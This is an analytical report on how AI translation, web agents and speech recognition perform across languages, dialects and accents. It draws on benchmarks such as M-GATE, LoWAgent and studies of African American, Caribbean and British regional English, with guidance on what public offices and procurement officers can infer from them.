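In M-GATE's grammar test, models judge whether a sentence contains an error. For each language, three professional linguists wrote sentences that test rules English does not have. In Finnish, for example, "to Thailand" is "Thaimaahan", and three of five trial models misjudged a sentence with the plausible but wrong "Thaimaaseen". The linguists kept only sentences that at least two of those five models misjudged, checked each other's work and discarded about one in six. Burkert and colleagues then chose the 50 hardest correct and 50 hardest faulty sentences in each language.

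They score the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of faulty sentences the model flags, and FN the number it misses. TN is the number of correct sentences it accepts, and FP the number it wrongly flags. A perfect model scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, flagged about 39 of the 50 faulty sentences in a typical language and accepted 29 of the 50 correct ones. That gives a score of (39 × 29 − 21 × 11) / √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40), or about 0.37. Its average over all languages was 0.36. The median model scored −0.02, no better than guessing.

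These figures come from sentences that the researchers chose because models get them wrong. On ordinary errors, the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. Modern models are useful for proofreading everyday mistakes but poor at catching the subtle ones that native speakers also make. On the hard test, models accepted faulty sentences more often than they rejected good ones, and on average they missed 56% of the errors.

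This tendency is a problem for an office whose staff cannot read the language, because it is weak evidence of a letter's quality when the model that wrote it finds no errors. A grammatical letter can still give the wrong deadline or leave out a condition.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy suffers before fluency does. In *Left Behind*, Beibitkhan (2026) asked eight models 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Average accuracy fell from 78.5% in English to 65.5% in Kazakh, while fluency fell from 100% to 89.0%. The 2-point difference between these declines looks like weak evidence by itself, but one model, Aya Expanse, lowered the fluency average sharply. It often answered in Kyrgyz, a related language, which earned zero for fluency, and its total score in Kazakh was so low that it must account for more than half of the average fall in fluency. The other seven models lost at most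 about 5 points in fluency.

It is still a small study by one person, who used another AI model to grade the answers. Five of the models, which Beibitkhan classes as trained mostly on English, lost only 4 points overall in Kazakh. The result is a reason to have someone check the facts in a fluent answer, but an office cannot use it to estimate how often those facts will be wrong.

An office without a reader of the language can check a translated letter by having it translated back, preferably by a different model so that one model's errors are less likely to cancel out. If the result is bad, the office has good reason not to send the letter. Awkward phrasing or the wrong level of politeness can disappear in the second translation, so a good result is weaker evidence. For letters that affect someone's income or legal status, this check can help the office decide which drafts a human reviewer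 should see first, but it cannot replace the reviewer.

### Filling in forms on a government portal

A web agent is a program in which a language model operates a website for the user by following links and filling in and submitting forms. *LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) tests web agents on six working websites in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic. One is a fictional government portal with services such as passports, land records, taxes and civil registration. The others are a shop, a forum, a used-car market, a railway booking site and an airline.

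All five versions of a site share the same code and records, so the agent has the same task in each language. AI translated the text, and native speakers reviewed it. The agent reads the page as text, with numbered links and forms, and must finish within 30 or 40 actions. It succeeds only if it gives the right answer or leaves the site's database in the right state. Some requests are impossible, and the agent has to recognise that.

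Pooled over the 450 text tasks on all six sites, the success rates of five of the models were:

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | 78.7% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (open-weight) | 64.2% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 49.1% | 30.9% |
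| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | 40.9% | 29.3% | 24.9% | 28.2% | 6.4% |

GPT-6 Luna failed 16.4% of such tasks in English and 31.1% in Amharic. It did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, in every language tested except Amharic, where the two were level.

On the government portal, by contrast, Gemini completed 76.0% of its tasks in English and 73.3% in Amharic, a difference of two tasks out of 75. It did slightly better in Hindi than in English. From English to Amharic, GPT-6 Luna fell from 76.0% to 68.0%, and GPT-OSS-20B from 41.3% to 26.7%. With only 75 tasks, gaps of a few points could easily be chance. Much of GPT-6 Luna's overall shortfall comes from the shop, where it dropped from 90.7% in English to 48.0% in Amharic. The more basic problem on the portal is that every model failed about a quarter or more of the tasks even in English.

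An agent that gives up wastes some of the user's time, while one that submits the wrong form may create a false record. Monjur and colleagues count both as failures. In their example from the shop, an agent working in Bengali found the right kind of product but skipped the price filter and chose an item outside the customer's price range. On a tax or benefits site, a user might not discover a similar mistake until a letter arrived.

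The researchers then added a cookie notice and an advertisement to each site. On the portal, Gemini's success rate in English fell from 76.0% to 5.3%, a much larger drop than any language caused. GPT-6 Luna did better, with 38.7% in English and 56.0% in Amharic. A public body that wants agents to work in every language might gain more from removing pop-ups than from switching models. But all the models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have helped. In M-GATE, turning reasoning on improved translation in all 27 comparisons, by 0.05 on average.

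### When the data cannot leave the building

A hospital or asylum office may have rules against sending personal files to an outside AI company. It can follow them by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but in the LoWAgent results the open-weight models were weaker in English and usually lost more in other languages. GPT-OSS-20B lost 33 points between English and Amharic, compared with 7 for Gemini. An office with strict data rules might therefore get a tolerable service in English and one that fails two times in three in Amharic. It could then relax the rules, leave Amharic out or wait. If it waits, staff may record privacy as the reason, even though better language coverage would have let the project go ahead under the same privacy rule.

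Training can narrow the gap. Monjur and colleagues trained two open-weight models further on 450 of the benchmark's task versions and tested them on the rest. The models improved by around 5% across languages, and by more in the four other languages than in English. The training and test tasks used the same six websites, so some of the gain may not carry over to a different site.

This problem matters particularly to the European Union because its Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to write to EU institutions in any treaty language and receive an answer in the same language. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald et al., 2026) tests nine models in all 24 official EU languages and six others. The models play 14 dialogue games with copies of themselves. In one, a player describes a word without using certain related words. In another, two players negotiate how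 to divide a set of items. A program scores each model out of 100, multiplying the share of games the model finishes without breaking the rules by the quality of its play.

| Model | English | German | Irish | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (commercial) | 91.8 | 90.7 | 84.9 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (commercial) | 84.4 | 85.5 | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 65.6 | 67.3 | 40.5 | 45.4 |
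| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 64.8 | 70.1 | 37.8 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B (open-weight) | 50.6 | 57.9 | 16.9 | 34.2 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B (open-weight) | 21.4 | 16.2 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

In every official EU language, both commercial models outscored all seven open-weight ones. Each commercial model reached more than 80% of its English score in its weakest EU language. No open-weight model reached more than 62%, and each one's weakest language was Irish or Maltese. The commercial results show that a model can perform well in a small language, even though the public web contains thousands of times less text in some of these languages than in English. The companies have not disclosed how they achieved this.

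Some open-weight models are also harder to host than others. Hakimov and colleagues ran Gemma, Apertus and a mid-sized Qwen model on their own hardware but reached the larger ones, including GLM and DeepSeek, through an outside hosting service. An office that used the same service would again be sending its data elsewhere. Qwen scored highest in Irish of the three self-hosted models, with 32.4. Skorobogat and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation, where GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of the model in LoWAgent, passed 61.0% of texts on high-resource chains and 1.3% on low-resource ones.

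### One test per language

Among the EU's official languages, Claude scored lowest in Spanish, at 70.0, below Irish and Maltese. The game material, which one AI model translated and another corrected, is a more likely cause than weaker Spanish. Native speakers checked six of the 30 languages, but not Spanish, Irish or Maltese. Hakimov and colleagues also ran each language only once. The results are good evidence of a wide gap between commercial and open-weight models, but poor evidence for ranking languages that are a few points apart.

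Many smaller languages have too few tests for a reader to check an odd result. An audit of 51 multilingual benchmarks found that 36% of the languages in them appear in only one. If a translator has made a mistake in the instructions for one of those languages, AI may appear to perform better or worse in it than it does, and readers have no second score to compare. In Spanish, they could set the odd result aside because many other tests cover the language.

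### What the extra tokens cost

Burkert and colleagues also measured how many tokens each language takes per character. Closely related European languages take about 1.1 times as many as English, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean take 2.5 to 4.7 times as many. For Khmer and Tigrinya, the ratio depends mostly on the provider. Google's tokenizer uses 2.2 times as many tokens per character for Khmer as for English, while Mistral's and NVIDIA's use 10 to 13 times as many for Khmer and Tigrinya. The same Khmer text can therefore cost about six times as much with one provider as with another, even at the same price per token.

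Suppose an office processes 10,000 letters a month, each 2,000 characters long, and pays $10 per million tokens. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so an English letter takes about 500 tokens and the office pays $50 a month. A Khmer letter of the same length takes 1,100 tokens with the efficient tokenizer, or $110 a month, and about 6,600 with the inefficient one, or $660 a month. The comparison with English is rough because the same message may need more or fewer characters in Khmer, but both Khmer figures are for the same text.

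For this office, even $660 is small next to a translator's salary, so token costs alone would seldom justify leaving a language out. They matter more for a national chatbot with millions of conversations. Token counts also limit how much of a long file a model can take in at once. A model limited to 100,000 tokens can fit 90 of these Khmer letters with the first tokenizer but only 15 with the second, and 15 might not cover one family's immigration file.

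In the EU study, where the models played the same games in every language, the median non-English language cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower. This comparison is probably more useful to most European administrations than the per-character figures, because it measures the cost of the same work. Reasoning can add much more to the cost than a language's script does. On the grammar test, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced about 790 times as many output tokens at its default reasoning setting as at its minimal one.

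### What a procurement officer can use

A benchmark is most useful for narrowing the options. If every available model scores around 0.3 in Guarani, a vendor who promises reliable letters in Guarani should have to prove it. M-GATE's translation scores can be compared between languages because the source sentences are the same. Its grammar test uses different sentences for each language, so those scores can only be compared between models in the same language. A model that scores higher on Nepali grammar than on Polish grammar doesn't necessarily know Nepali better.

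A score also applies only to the model version and settings tested. Turning on reasoning improved xAI's Grok 4.20 at translation but reduced its grammar score from 0.20 to almost zero. A vendor may use a cheaper version than the one in the published table, or change models after the contract begins. The contract can require the vendor to name the model and its settings, and to repeat the tests after any change.

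Benchmarks leave out much of what public offices deal with. Burkert and colleagues excluded languages without one widely accepted written standard, so M-GATE has no score for Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. All its translations are from English, so a Dutch office that writes to Tigrinya speakers would have to guess how well a model translates from Dutch to Tigrinya. None of these tests uses an institution's own letters, with their abbreviations and legal terms, and none measures what happens to a person who acts on a mistake.

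The officer can learn more by having a qualified reader check a sample of real translated letters. If the reader finds no serious errors in 100 letters, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In an office that sends 10,000 such letters a year, up to 300 people could receive a letter with a serious error. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 letters without a serious error.

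## Speech recognition and English dialects in the United States and the Caribbean

English has more training data than any other language, yet speech recognition makes far more mistakes with some English speakers than with others. A public body that buys transcription software for English may not think to check which English speakers it transcribes poorly.

### Five commercial systems in 2020

Most later research cites *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, which Allison Koenecke and colleagues published in 2020. They ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and compared more than 2,000 matched stretches of speech. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

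Many of the Black speakers used African American English, a dialect with its own regular pronunciation and grammar. The software made more errors on speech that contained more features of the dialect. The systems combined an acoustic model, which matches sounds to possible words, with a language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another. To find out which was responsible, Koenecke and colleagues compared phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, and the gap in error rates was just as large. Grammar and vocabulary could not explain this gap, so the researchers concluded that the main cause was the acoustic models, which had probably been trained on too little Black speech.

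That comparison does not rule out the recordings themselves as a cause. The interviews with Black speakers took place in North Carolina, Washington and upstate New York, while those with white speakers came from a separate collection recorded in California. If one set of interviewers used worse microphones or noisier rooms, the software would do worse on the same phrase. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (2024), Li, Cohen and Pakhomov call this "confounding by provenance", because both dialect and sound quality vary with where a recording comes from. They found that differences in recording practice within the African American collection affected Whisper's accuracy. Nobody has worked out how much of the 16-point gap is due to the recordings.

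### Sixteen systems in four years

Many people expect larger models trained on more speech to close such gaps without special effort. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots*. They ran 16 systems, released between October 2021 and November 2025 by eight organisations including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, on the same eight sets of recordings. In each set, they took the accent with the highest average error rate and subtracted the error rate for a standard accent, usually mainstream American English.

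The average gap over the four years ranged from 9 points to 26. It narrowed significantly in only two of the eight sets. In one, covering British and Irish accents, the gap widened again with the last four systems. In the other, the system that did best with Vietnamese-accented English still had an error rate 10 points higher on it than on mainstream American speech.

Newer systems were often worse than older ones, and the losses were largest for minority accents. When a newer system did worse than an earlier one on one set of read sentences, it lost an average of 2.6 points for mainstream American speakers and 14.4 for people whose first language was Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda. The largest drop for Nkore speakers was 65 points, from a version of Whisper to Meta's MMS, which Meta built to cover more than 1,000 languages. Meta's later recogniser for 1,600 languages had an error rate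 15 points higher on unscripted Korean-accented English than a system NVIDIA had released four months earlier. Developers may not notice such losses, because only 12 of the 61 test results they reported for these systems came from datasets chosen with accents in mind.

With 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to reach about 0.5 to count as statistically significant, so a moderate improvement in the other six sets could have gone undetected. For the only unscripted set, the mainstream American baseline is a single recording made by one of the researchers. None of the eight sets contains African American English, so Metzger and colleagues did not measure the gap that Koenecke found, though they give good reason to doubt that it will disappear with time. A public body that repeats its tests after a software update therefore needs recordings of its callers' accents.

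### Four groups from one region

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of the recording problem by using speakers from a single collection made in Washington State. All 16 were native English speakers and long-term residents of the region. Four were African American, four white, four Chicanx (Mexican American) and four Yakama, members of a Native American nation. Each read words aloud in the sentence "write ___ today", which gave about four hours of speech. Scott and colleagues presented the study at a conference in May 2026 but had tested the systems in 2022.

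| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| Chicanx | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

The average gap between African American and white speakers was 5 points, much smaller than in the 2020 study. Better-matched recordings may be part of the reason, but the systems were also newer, and people use fewer dialect features when reading a word list than when talking in an interview. Comparing the two studies therefore does not show how much the recordings mattered.

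Scott and colleagues found gaps that varied between systems, although they describe them as consistent. Apple and Google each had a 10-point gap between African American and white speakers, Amazon had 2 and IBM none. The choice of vendor made more difference than the speaker's background. Amazon's error rate for the group it served worst was 13%, lower than any competitor's rate for white speakers. Each group had only four people, however, so one speaker with a high error rate could shift an average by several points.

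The researchers attribute the gap mainly to vowels. Some speakers pronounce "caught" and "cot" differently, for example, while others pronounce them alike, and software trained mostly on one pattern may confuse the words. The evidence for this is weak. For Apple's system, 13 of the 1,854 errors on African American speakers coincided with one of the three pronunciation features that the researchers counted, compared with 10 of the 1,218 errors on white speakers. These features therefore account for 3 of the 636 additional errors on African American speakers.

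### Pronunciation and grammar

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) provides a better test of causes by examining one feature of pronunciation and one of grammar. The first is dropping the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes". The second is leaving out "is" or "are" where standard English could shorten it, as in "She happy". Mojarad and Tang ran 10,036 stretches of speech by 223 African American speakers through five freely available systems, including the smallest version of Whisper. Some stretches contained words with such clusters, some contained a place where "is" or "are" could be left out, and some contained both.

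A missing "is" or "are" raised the word error rate by 9.7 to 13.6 points, depending on the system. A dropped consonant made the software more likely to get that word wrong, but it raised the error rate for the whole stretch of speech by at most 3.2 points. For four of the five systems, this increase disappeared when each stretch counted only once. When both features occurred together, their combined effect was roughly the sum of their separate effects.

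This does not contradict the 2020 comparison of identical phrases. That test used phrases with the same words and therefore the same grammar, so it could show that pronunciation alone produces a gap, but not whether grammar would widen it in ordinary conversation. Mojarad and Tang's results suggest that it does. Their results don't show which feature causes more errors overall, because dropped consonants are very common in African American English, a missing "is" or "are" is less common, and the study included only speech with at least one of the two.

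The true effect of pronunciation may be larger than the measured one. Alignment software decided whether a speaker had dropped a consonant, and it agreed with one human annotator 64% of the time and with another 41%. The two humans agreed only 60% of the time. Mislabelled words make any real difference look smaller. Some errors were also correct in a sense, since one type of system often wrote "tes" when the speaker said "tes", while the reference transcript used the standard spelling.

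How much the grammatical errors matter depends on what the software wrote, which Mojarad and Tang did not analyse. If a speaker says "They almost alike" and the transcript reads "They are almost alike", the added word gives an error rate of 33%, but a caseworker would still understand what the speaker meant. But the software was also more likely to get other words wrong in the same stretch of speech, so some of the errors probably change the meaning.

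Poor recordings are a smaller concern in this study than in the 2020 study. The collection includes interviews from 1966, but the statistical analysis gives each speaker a separate baseline, so a bad tape mostly raises that baseline and has little influence on the comparison between sentences. However, the study includes no white speakers and no current commercial system, so it cannot show how large the racial gap is today. The larger of two related models had an overall error rate 5.8 points lower, but the increase in errors from a missing "is" or "are" was no smaller. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text. They also cite evidence that developers' quality filters remove it more often than mainstream American English.

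### The street name

A speech recognition model can have a low average error rate and still fail on the one word that a service needs. To test this, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, asked 78 people in the United States to record the sentence "I'm on ..." with each of 29 San Francisco street names, such as Alemany, Cesar Chavez and Junipero Serra. They ran the 2,262 recordings through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft.

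The models got the street name wrong 44% of the time on average. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a company summary of the same research, puts the figure at 39%. It also reports that Whisper Large, with a general word error rate of 14%, got 27% of the street names wrong. The models recognised the street 64% of the time for people who spoke only English and 46% of the time for people whose main language was not English. When the researchers looked up the wrong names on a map, the locations were on average 1.26 miles from the intended ones for English-only speakers and 2.40 miles away for speakers with another main language.

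These differences are between people with different main languages, not between American dialects. The participants were online workers reading names from a list, and some may never have heard how San Franciscans say "Arguello". Residents might do better, but visitors also call taxis and ambulances.

Other tests show why such failures rarely affect the overall word error rate. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of dictation software, Deepgram's system wrote names correctly 9.7 percentage points less often than other words. Only 183 of the 10,776 words were names, so the gap added about 0.2 points to its word error rate. The problem appeared mostly in whispered messages and recordings with a fan running. On quiet recordings, no system was clearly worse at names, which suggests that a test in a silent office would miss it.

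Short answers are generally hard to transcribe because the software has few surrounding words to help it choose between similar sounds. *Decoding disparities*, a 2024 study of conversations between home-care nurses and Black and white patients, reports that Amazon's general system had a word error rate of 86% on utterances of under five words and 37% on those of more than eleven. Much of the difference arose because the software assigned words to the wrong person. In *CARB* (2026), a test with native speakers and learners of English, one-word answers had error rates of 34% to 68%. Giving the software context reduced errors, but also made it more likely to replace what a person had said with the expected answer. This is a serious fault in a benefits interview, where the unusual answer may be the one that matters.

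Fine-tuning on a city's own street names greatly improved recognition of them. Zhou and colleagues used speech-generating software to produce sentences in languages such as Spanish with an English street name in the middle, as in "Estoy en Washington", so that the name had a Spanish pronunciation. They extracted the audio of the names and trained a small version of Whisper on fewer than 1,000 of these clips. Its accuracy on real recordings more than doubled for people whose main language was not English and rose by 60% for multilingual speakers. Training on other street names raised overall accuracy only from just over 40% to 46%. A city would therefore have to train on its own list of streets, which it can usually download, but it would not need new recordings of residents.

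### Speakers who adjust or give up

Error rates also don't measure what people do after a mistake. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 people in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. Most were Black, Hispanic, Creole or Native American, and all described themselves as speakers of underrepresented dialects. When voice technology failed to understand them, 83% repeated themselves. At the three sites where the questionnaire offered these options, 71% slowed down and 73% spoke louder. One participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Another wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

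About half of the participants (49.8%) said that they stopped using the technology, from 36% on the Gulf Coast to 80% in Tucson. The question was about how they cope with failures, so some may have meant that they gave up on one occasion, not for good. Because the researchers recruited through community centres, advertisements and word of mouth, their figures describe only these participants. They included no speakers of mainstream American English, so the figures cannot show how much more often the participants give up than other Americans do. The earlier *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) also found that recognition errors made African American users feel excluded.

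This behaviour distorts the evidence institutions have about their systems. A benefits office that judges its automated phone line by completed calls would underestimate the error rate for people speaking normally, because it leaves out everyone who hung up, and many of those who stayed will have changed how they speak. To find out how well the line works, the office has to count abandoned calls as well and ask people why they gave up. Some might be willing to help, since three-quarters of Liang and Wassink's participants said they would contribute recordings of their voices to improve such systems.

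### What forty hours of Jamaican music can do

*Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription* (Madden, Stone and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the few estimates of how much transcribed recordings could improve speech recognition. Jamaican Patois, also called Jamaican Creole, draws much of its vocabulary from English but differs from it in grammar and pronunciation. People seldom write it, so there is little transcribed speech to train on. For the paper, researchers at the Jamaica Artificial Intelligence Association transcribed 5,110 thirty-second clips of Jamaican songs by hand, nearly 43 hours in all, and used them to fine-tune four sizes of Whisper.

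Without fine-tuning, Whisper Large had a word error rate of 89% on the songs, compared with about 5% on standard English. The smaller Whisper Medium reached 30% after training on 40 hours of audio. Other researchers describe this as a fall from 89% to 30%, but the two figures come from different models. Some of the improvement may also come from learning the local spelling, since writing "them" where the transcriber wrote "dem" counts as an error.

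| Training data | Tiny | Base | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 79% | 69% | 51% | 40% |
| 35 hours | 73% | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| 40 hours | 70% | 58% | 41% | 30% |

Madden and colleagues fitted a formula to these twelve results, where M is the number of parameters in the model and D the hours of training data:

WER = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

Doubling the data multiplies the error rate by 2^(−0.269), or about 0.83, a cut of 17%. Halving the error rate takes 2^(1/0.269), or about 13, times as much data. A system with 40 hours of transcribed recordings and a 30% error rate would need about 530 hours to reach 15%, and about 31,000 hours to reach the 5% that Whisper achieves on standard English.

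The formula may underestimate how much larger models improve with more data. It applies one rate of improvement to all four sizes, but doubling the data from 20 to 40 hours reduced the error rate by 11% for Tiny and by 25% for Medium. If Medium kept improving at that rate, halving its error would take about five times as much data, or a little over 200 hours. Both estimates are uncertain because the experiments stopped at 40 hours. A larger model would also help. According to the formula, Whisper Large would reach an error rate of about 27% after fine-tuning on the same songs.

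Songs are also an odd basis for planning a public service, because they have instruments in the background and people sing differently from how they talk. A clinic or call centre would need recordings of ordinary conversation, and a model trained on songs might do better or worse on conversation than these figures suggest. Still, a health ministry could pay for a few hundred hours of transcribed speech.

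### Emergency calls

An error over one word could do the most harm in emergency services. According to Zhou and colleagues, Metro Nashville, in Tennessee, has had live transcription of emergency calls since June 2024. They did not test that system, so their 44% error rate for street names does not show how often it gets an address wrong. The risk depends heavily on how the transcript is used, because a call-taker who is listening can ask the caller to repeat the street, but someone who reads the transcript later, or a program that extracts the address from it, cannot.

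The Caribbean so far has only a proposed system. *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025) describes a design for sorting emergency calls when a hurricane or earthquake leaves more callers than dispatchers. Waiting callers would record a description of the problem, and the software would determine how soon a dispatcher should take each call. It would run without an internet connection on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and take 45 to 60 seconds per call. Dispatchers would still judge the medical urgency of each case.

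The software uses three signals. The first is the confidence that a version of Whisper, fine-tuned on Caribbean broadcasts, assigns to its transcript. The second is a language model's rating of the content's urgency from 0 to 100, in which "Pickney dem trap inna di fire" (children are trapped in the fire) gets 80 and a report of a pothole gets 10. The third is how distressed the caller sounds, judged by the pitch, loudness and unsteadiness of their voice. Galbraith and colleagues argue that people under severe stress tend to shift from standard English towards Patois or another creole, which the software transcribes badly. A call with a poor transcript and a distressed voice would therefore go to the front of the queue.

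The design uses poor language coverage as a signal instead of waiting for coverage to improve. Nobody has tried it on real emergency calls, and the researchers say that no collection of Caribbean emergency speech exists to test it on. Distress is also harder to judge in real calls than in laboratory tests. The researchers cite a study in which software recognised emotions correctly 63% of the time in a standard set of recordings, but only 45.6% in real emergency calls.

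They also overstate the case for their choice of model. They picked Whisper Medium over Large partly because they concluded from the Patois formula that more data helps more than a bigger model. The exponents are 0.269 for data and 0.255 for model size, so doubling either has almost the same effect.

A calm caller who speaks Patois is the hardest case for this design. If a nurse calmly reports a collapsed patient in standard English, the transcript is good, the content score is high and the call moves up the queue. The same report from an equally calm Patois speaker may produce a transcript too garbled for the language model to recognise the emergency. The software flags the call for immediate human review if confidence is below 0.4. If confidence is between 0.4 and 0.7, a call with a low content score and no sign of distress goes into the routine queue, marked as a possible technical fault.

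## Regional accents in British public services

AI transcription is already common in British social work. By early 2026, 85 local authorities were using it in social care, according to research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies the social effects of AI. The charity CARE cites the figure in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of the transcribed conversations are in English, which every vendor supports, but many of the speakers have accents that speech recognition handles less well. Researchers have measured its errors in Scotland, Newcastle and West Yorkshire, while councils have mostly measured the time the tools save.

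### Calls to an advice charity and a housing association

In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects*, Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 on real calls to two unnamed Scottish organisations. One is a charity in the north-east that advises on debt, benefits, housing and immigration. The other is a housing association in the south-east, whose callers ask whether they qualify for a home or complain about a neighbour. Both organisations use the transcripts to write summaries for their files and to follow up with clients, so a transcription error can affect what happens to a caller later.

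For comparison, the researchers used a public collection of people from around the British Isles reading aloud into a studio microphone. They then fine-tuned one copy of Whisper on 47 hours of the advice calls and another on 46 hours of the housing calls. They tested all three models on about five further hours from each organisation. The word error rates were:

| Model | Read sentences | Advice calls (north-east) | Housing calls (south-east) |
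|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.6% | 33.6% | 22.2% |
| Fine-tuned on advice calls | 4.0% | 24.0% | 20.8% |
| Fine-tuned on housing calls | 4.0% | 30.8% | 17.3% |

Training on an organisation's own calls cut errors by 29% for the advice charity and 22% for the housing association. Training on calls from the other organisation, in a different region, cut them by only 8% and 6%, a little under a third as much. An organisation with no recordings of its own would therefore benefit from using another's, but much less than if it had its own.

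The improvement may have carried over for reasons other than accent. Both sets of recordings are telephone conversations between an adviser and a member of the public, and housing comes up in both. The models also picked up transcription habits, such as whether to write "all right" or "alright", and Torgbi and colleagues attribute a significant share of the remaining errors to such differences. Fine-tuning did correct some misheard words, such as "female", which Whisper had written as "email". But it also introduced mistakes. When a speaker in the studio collection said it was "snowing" in Copenhagen, one fine-tuned model wrote "now ending" and the other wrote "9".

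The jump from 3.6% to 33.6% doesn't measure the effect of accent either, because people speak less clearly on the phone than when they read aloud, and Whisper may have been trained on the public recordings. Most of the callers had Scottish accents (78% at the charity and 93% at the housing association), and the researchers give no separate error rate for the others. The results are useful to the charity because they show how badly Whisper transcribes its calls, but they don't show how much better it would do with callers from London.

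### Two hundred hours of acted calls

Few organisations could repeat this kind of training, because people who call an advice line discuss private matters such as their debts, immigration status and relationships. In the Scottish study, the researchers at the University of Bath worked only with public data and passed their methods to the company that handled the recordings. The recordings never left the company, which had to destroy them within three months, so nobody else can train a model on them.

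In a second paper, *Inclusive ASR for Critical Public Services* (Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues, 2025), largely the same team says fine-tuning on real legal-aid and housing calls is infeasible because the services are so sensitive. The researchers instead collected more than 200 hours of calls simulated by actors, aiming to cover regional dialects. Models trained on the acted calls did better on real speech.

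Acted recordings contain no confidential client information, so a developer can keep them and train later models on them. However, an actor may exaggerate an accent or speak more clearly than a frightened tenant on a bad line. The improvement on real speech suggests that this weakness is tolerable. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, funded the first study.

### How Newcastle speech goes wrong

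Serditova and Tang (2026), in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, looked for dialect features that cause speech recognition errors. They first tested four systems on a tenth of their recordings of spontaneous speech from Tyneside, in north-east England. Google's and Deepgram's systems made so many mistakes that the researchers dropped them. The best of the four, from the transcription company Rev, still had an average word error rate of 32%.

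Two phoneticians then compared Rev's transcripts with the audio for 83 speakers and classified 3,005 errors that they could trace to the dialect. Pronunciation caused 61%. Newcastle speakers often pronounce the vowel in "like" differently from southerners, and Rev's system turned "reminded" into "remained", "mind" into "mean" and "bikes" into "backs". It also wrote "wake" for "work" and "bus" for "baths". Vocabulary accounted for 20% of the errors and grammar for 8%. In about 10% of the errors, the software replaced a dialect form with a standard one, such as "my life" for "me life", which does little harm unless someone needs the exact words.

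These percentages leave out errors caused by noise or by people talking over each other, so they do not show how much of the 32% is due to dialect.

Speakers aged 61 to 90 had 31% of the errors, and those aged 21 to 40 had 18%. A higher error rate among older speakers would matter for adult social care, which serves many older people. But Serditova and Tang counted errors per speaker, not per word, so people who talked longer would have more of them. Their final statistical model also does not include age.

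### Police interviews in two accents

Police in England and Wales record interviews with suspects, and clerks with little training in transcription write them up. The clerks summarise long stretches, and courts often rely on the written record instead of the audio. In *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews* (2023), a linguist at the University of York tested whether software could give clerks a complete first draft to correct.

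The speech came from mock interviews in which young men played suspected drug traffickers. Two had a standard southern accent and two a West Yorkshire accent. The researcher took eight short utterances from each man, made a second version of each with background noise, and ran all 64 recordings through systems from Amazon, Google and Rev. Amazon's made the fewest errors:

| Amazon's errors | Southern, studio | West Yorkshire, studio | Southern, noise | West Yorkshire, noise |
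|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 13.9% | 19.2% | 15.4% | 26.4% |
| Words left out | 20 | 13 | 26 | 16 |
| Wrong words | 16 | 33 | 14 | 46 |
| Wrong content words | 6 | 16 | 5 | 29 |

Amazon's system got several times as many content words (nouns, verbs and other words that carry most of the meaning) wrong for the Yorkshiremen. Yet across the three systems, accent did not significantly predict the word error rate (p = 0.26). If accent made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four.

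Both results can be true because the word error rate counts a missing "um" the same as a wrong content word. More than half of the words Amazon left out when transcribing the studio recordings were fillers like this. The wrong content words included one Yorkshire speaker's "muddy", which was transcribed as "moody".

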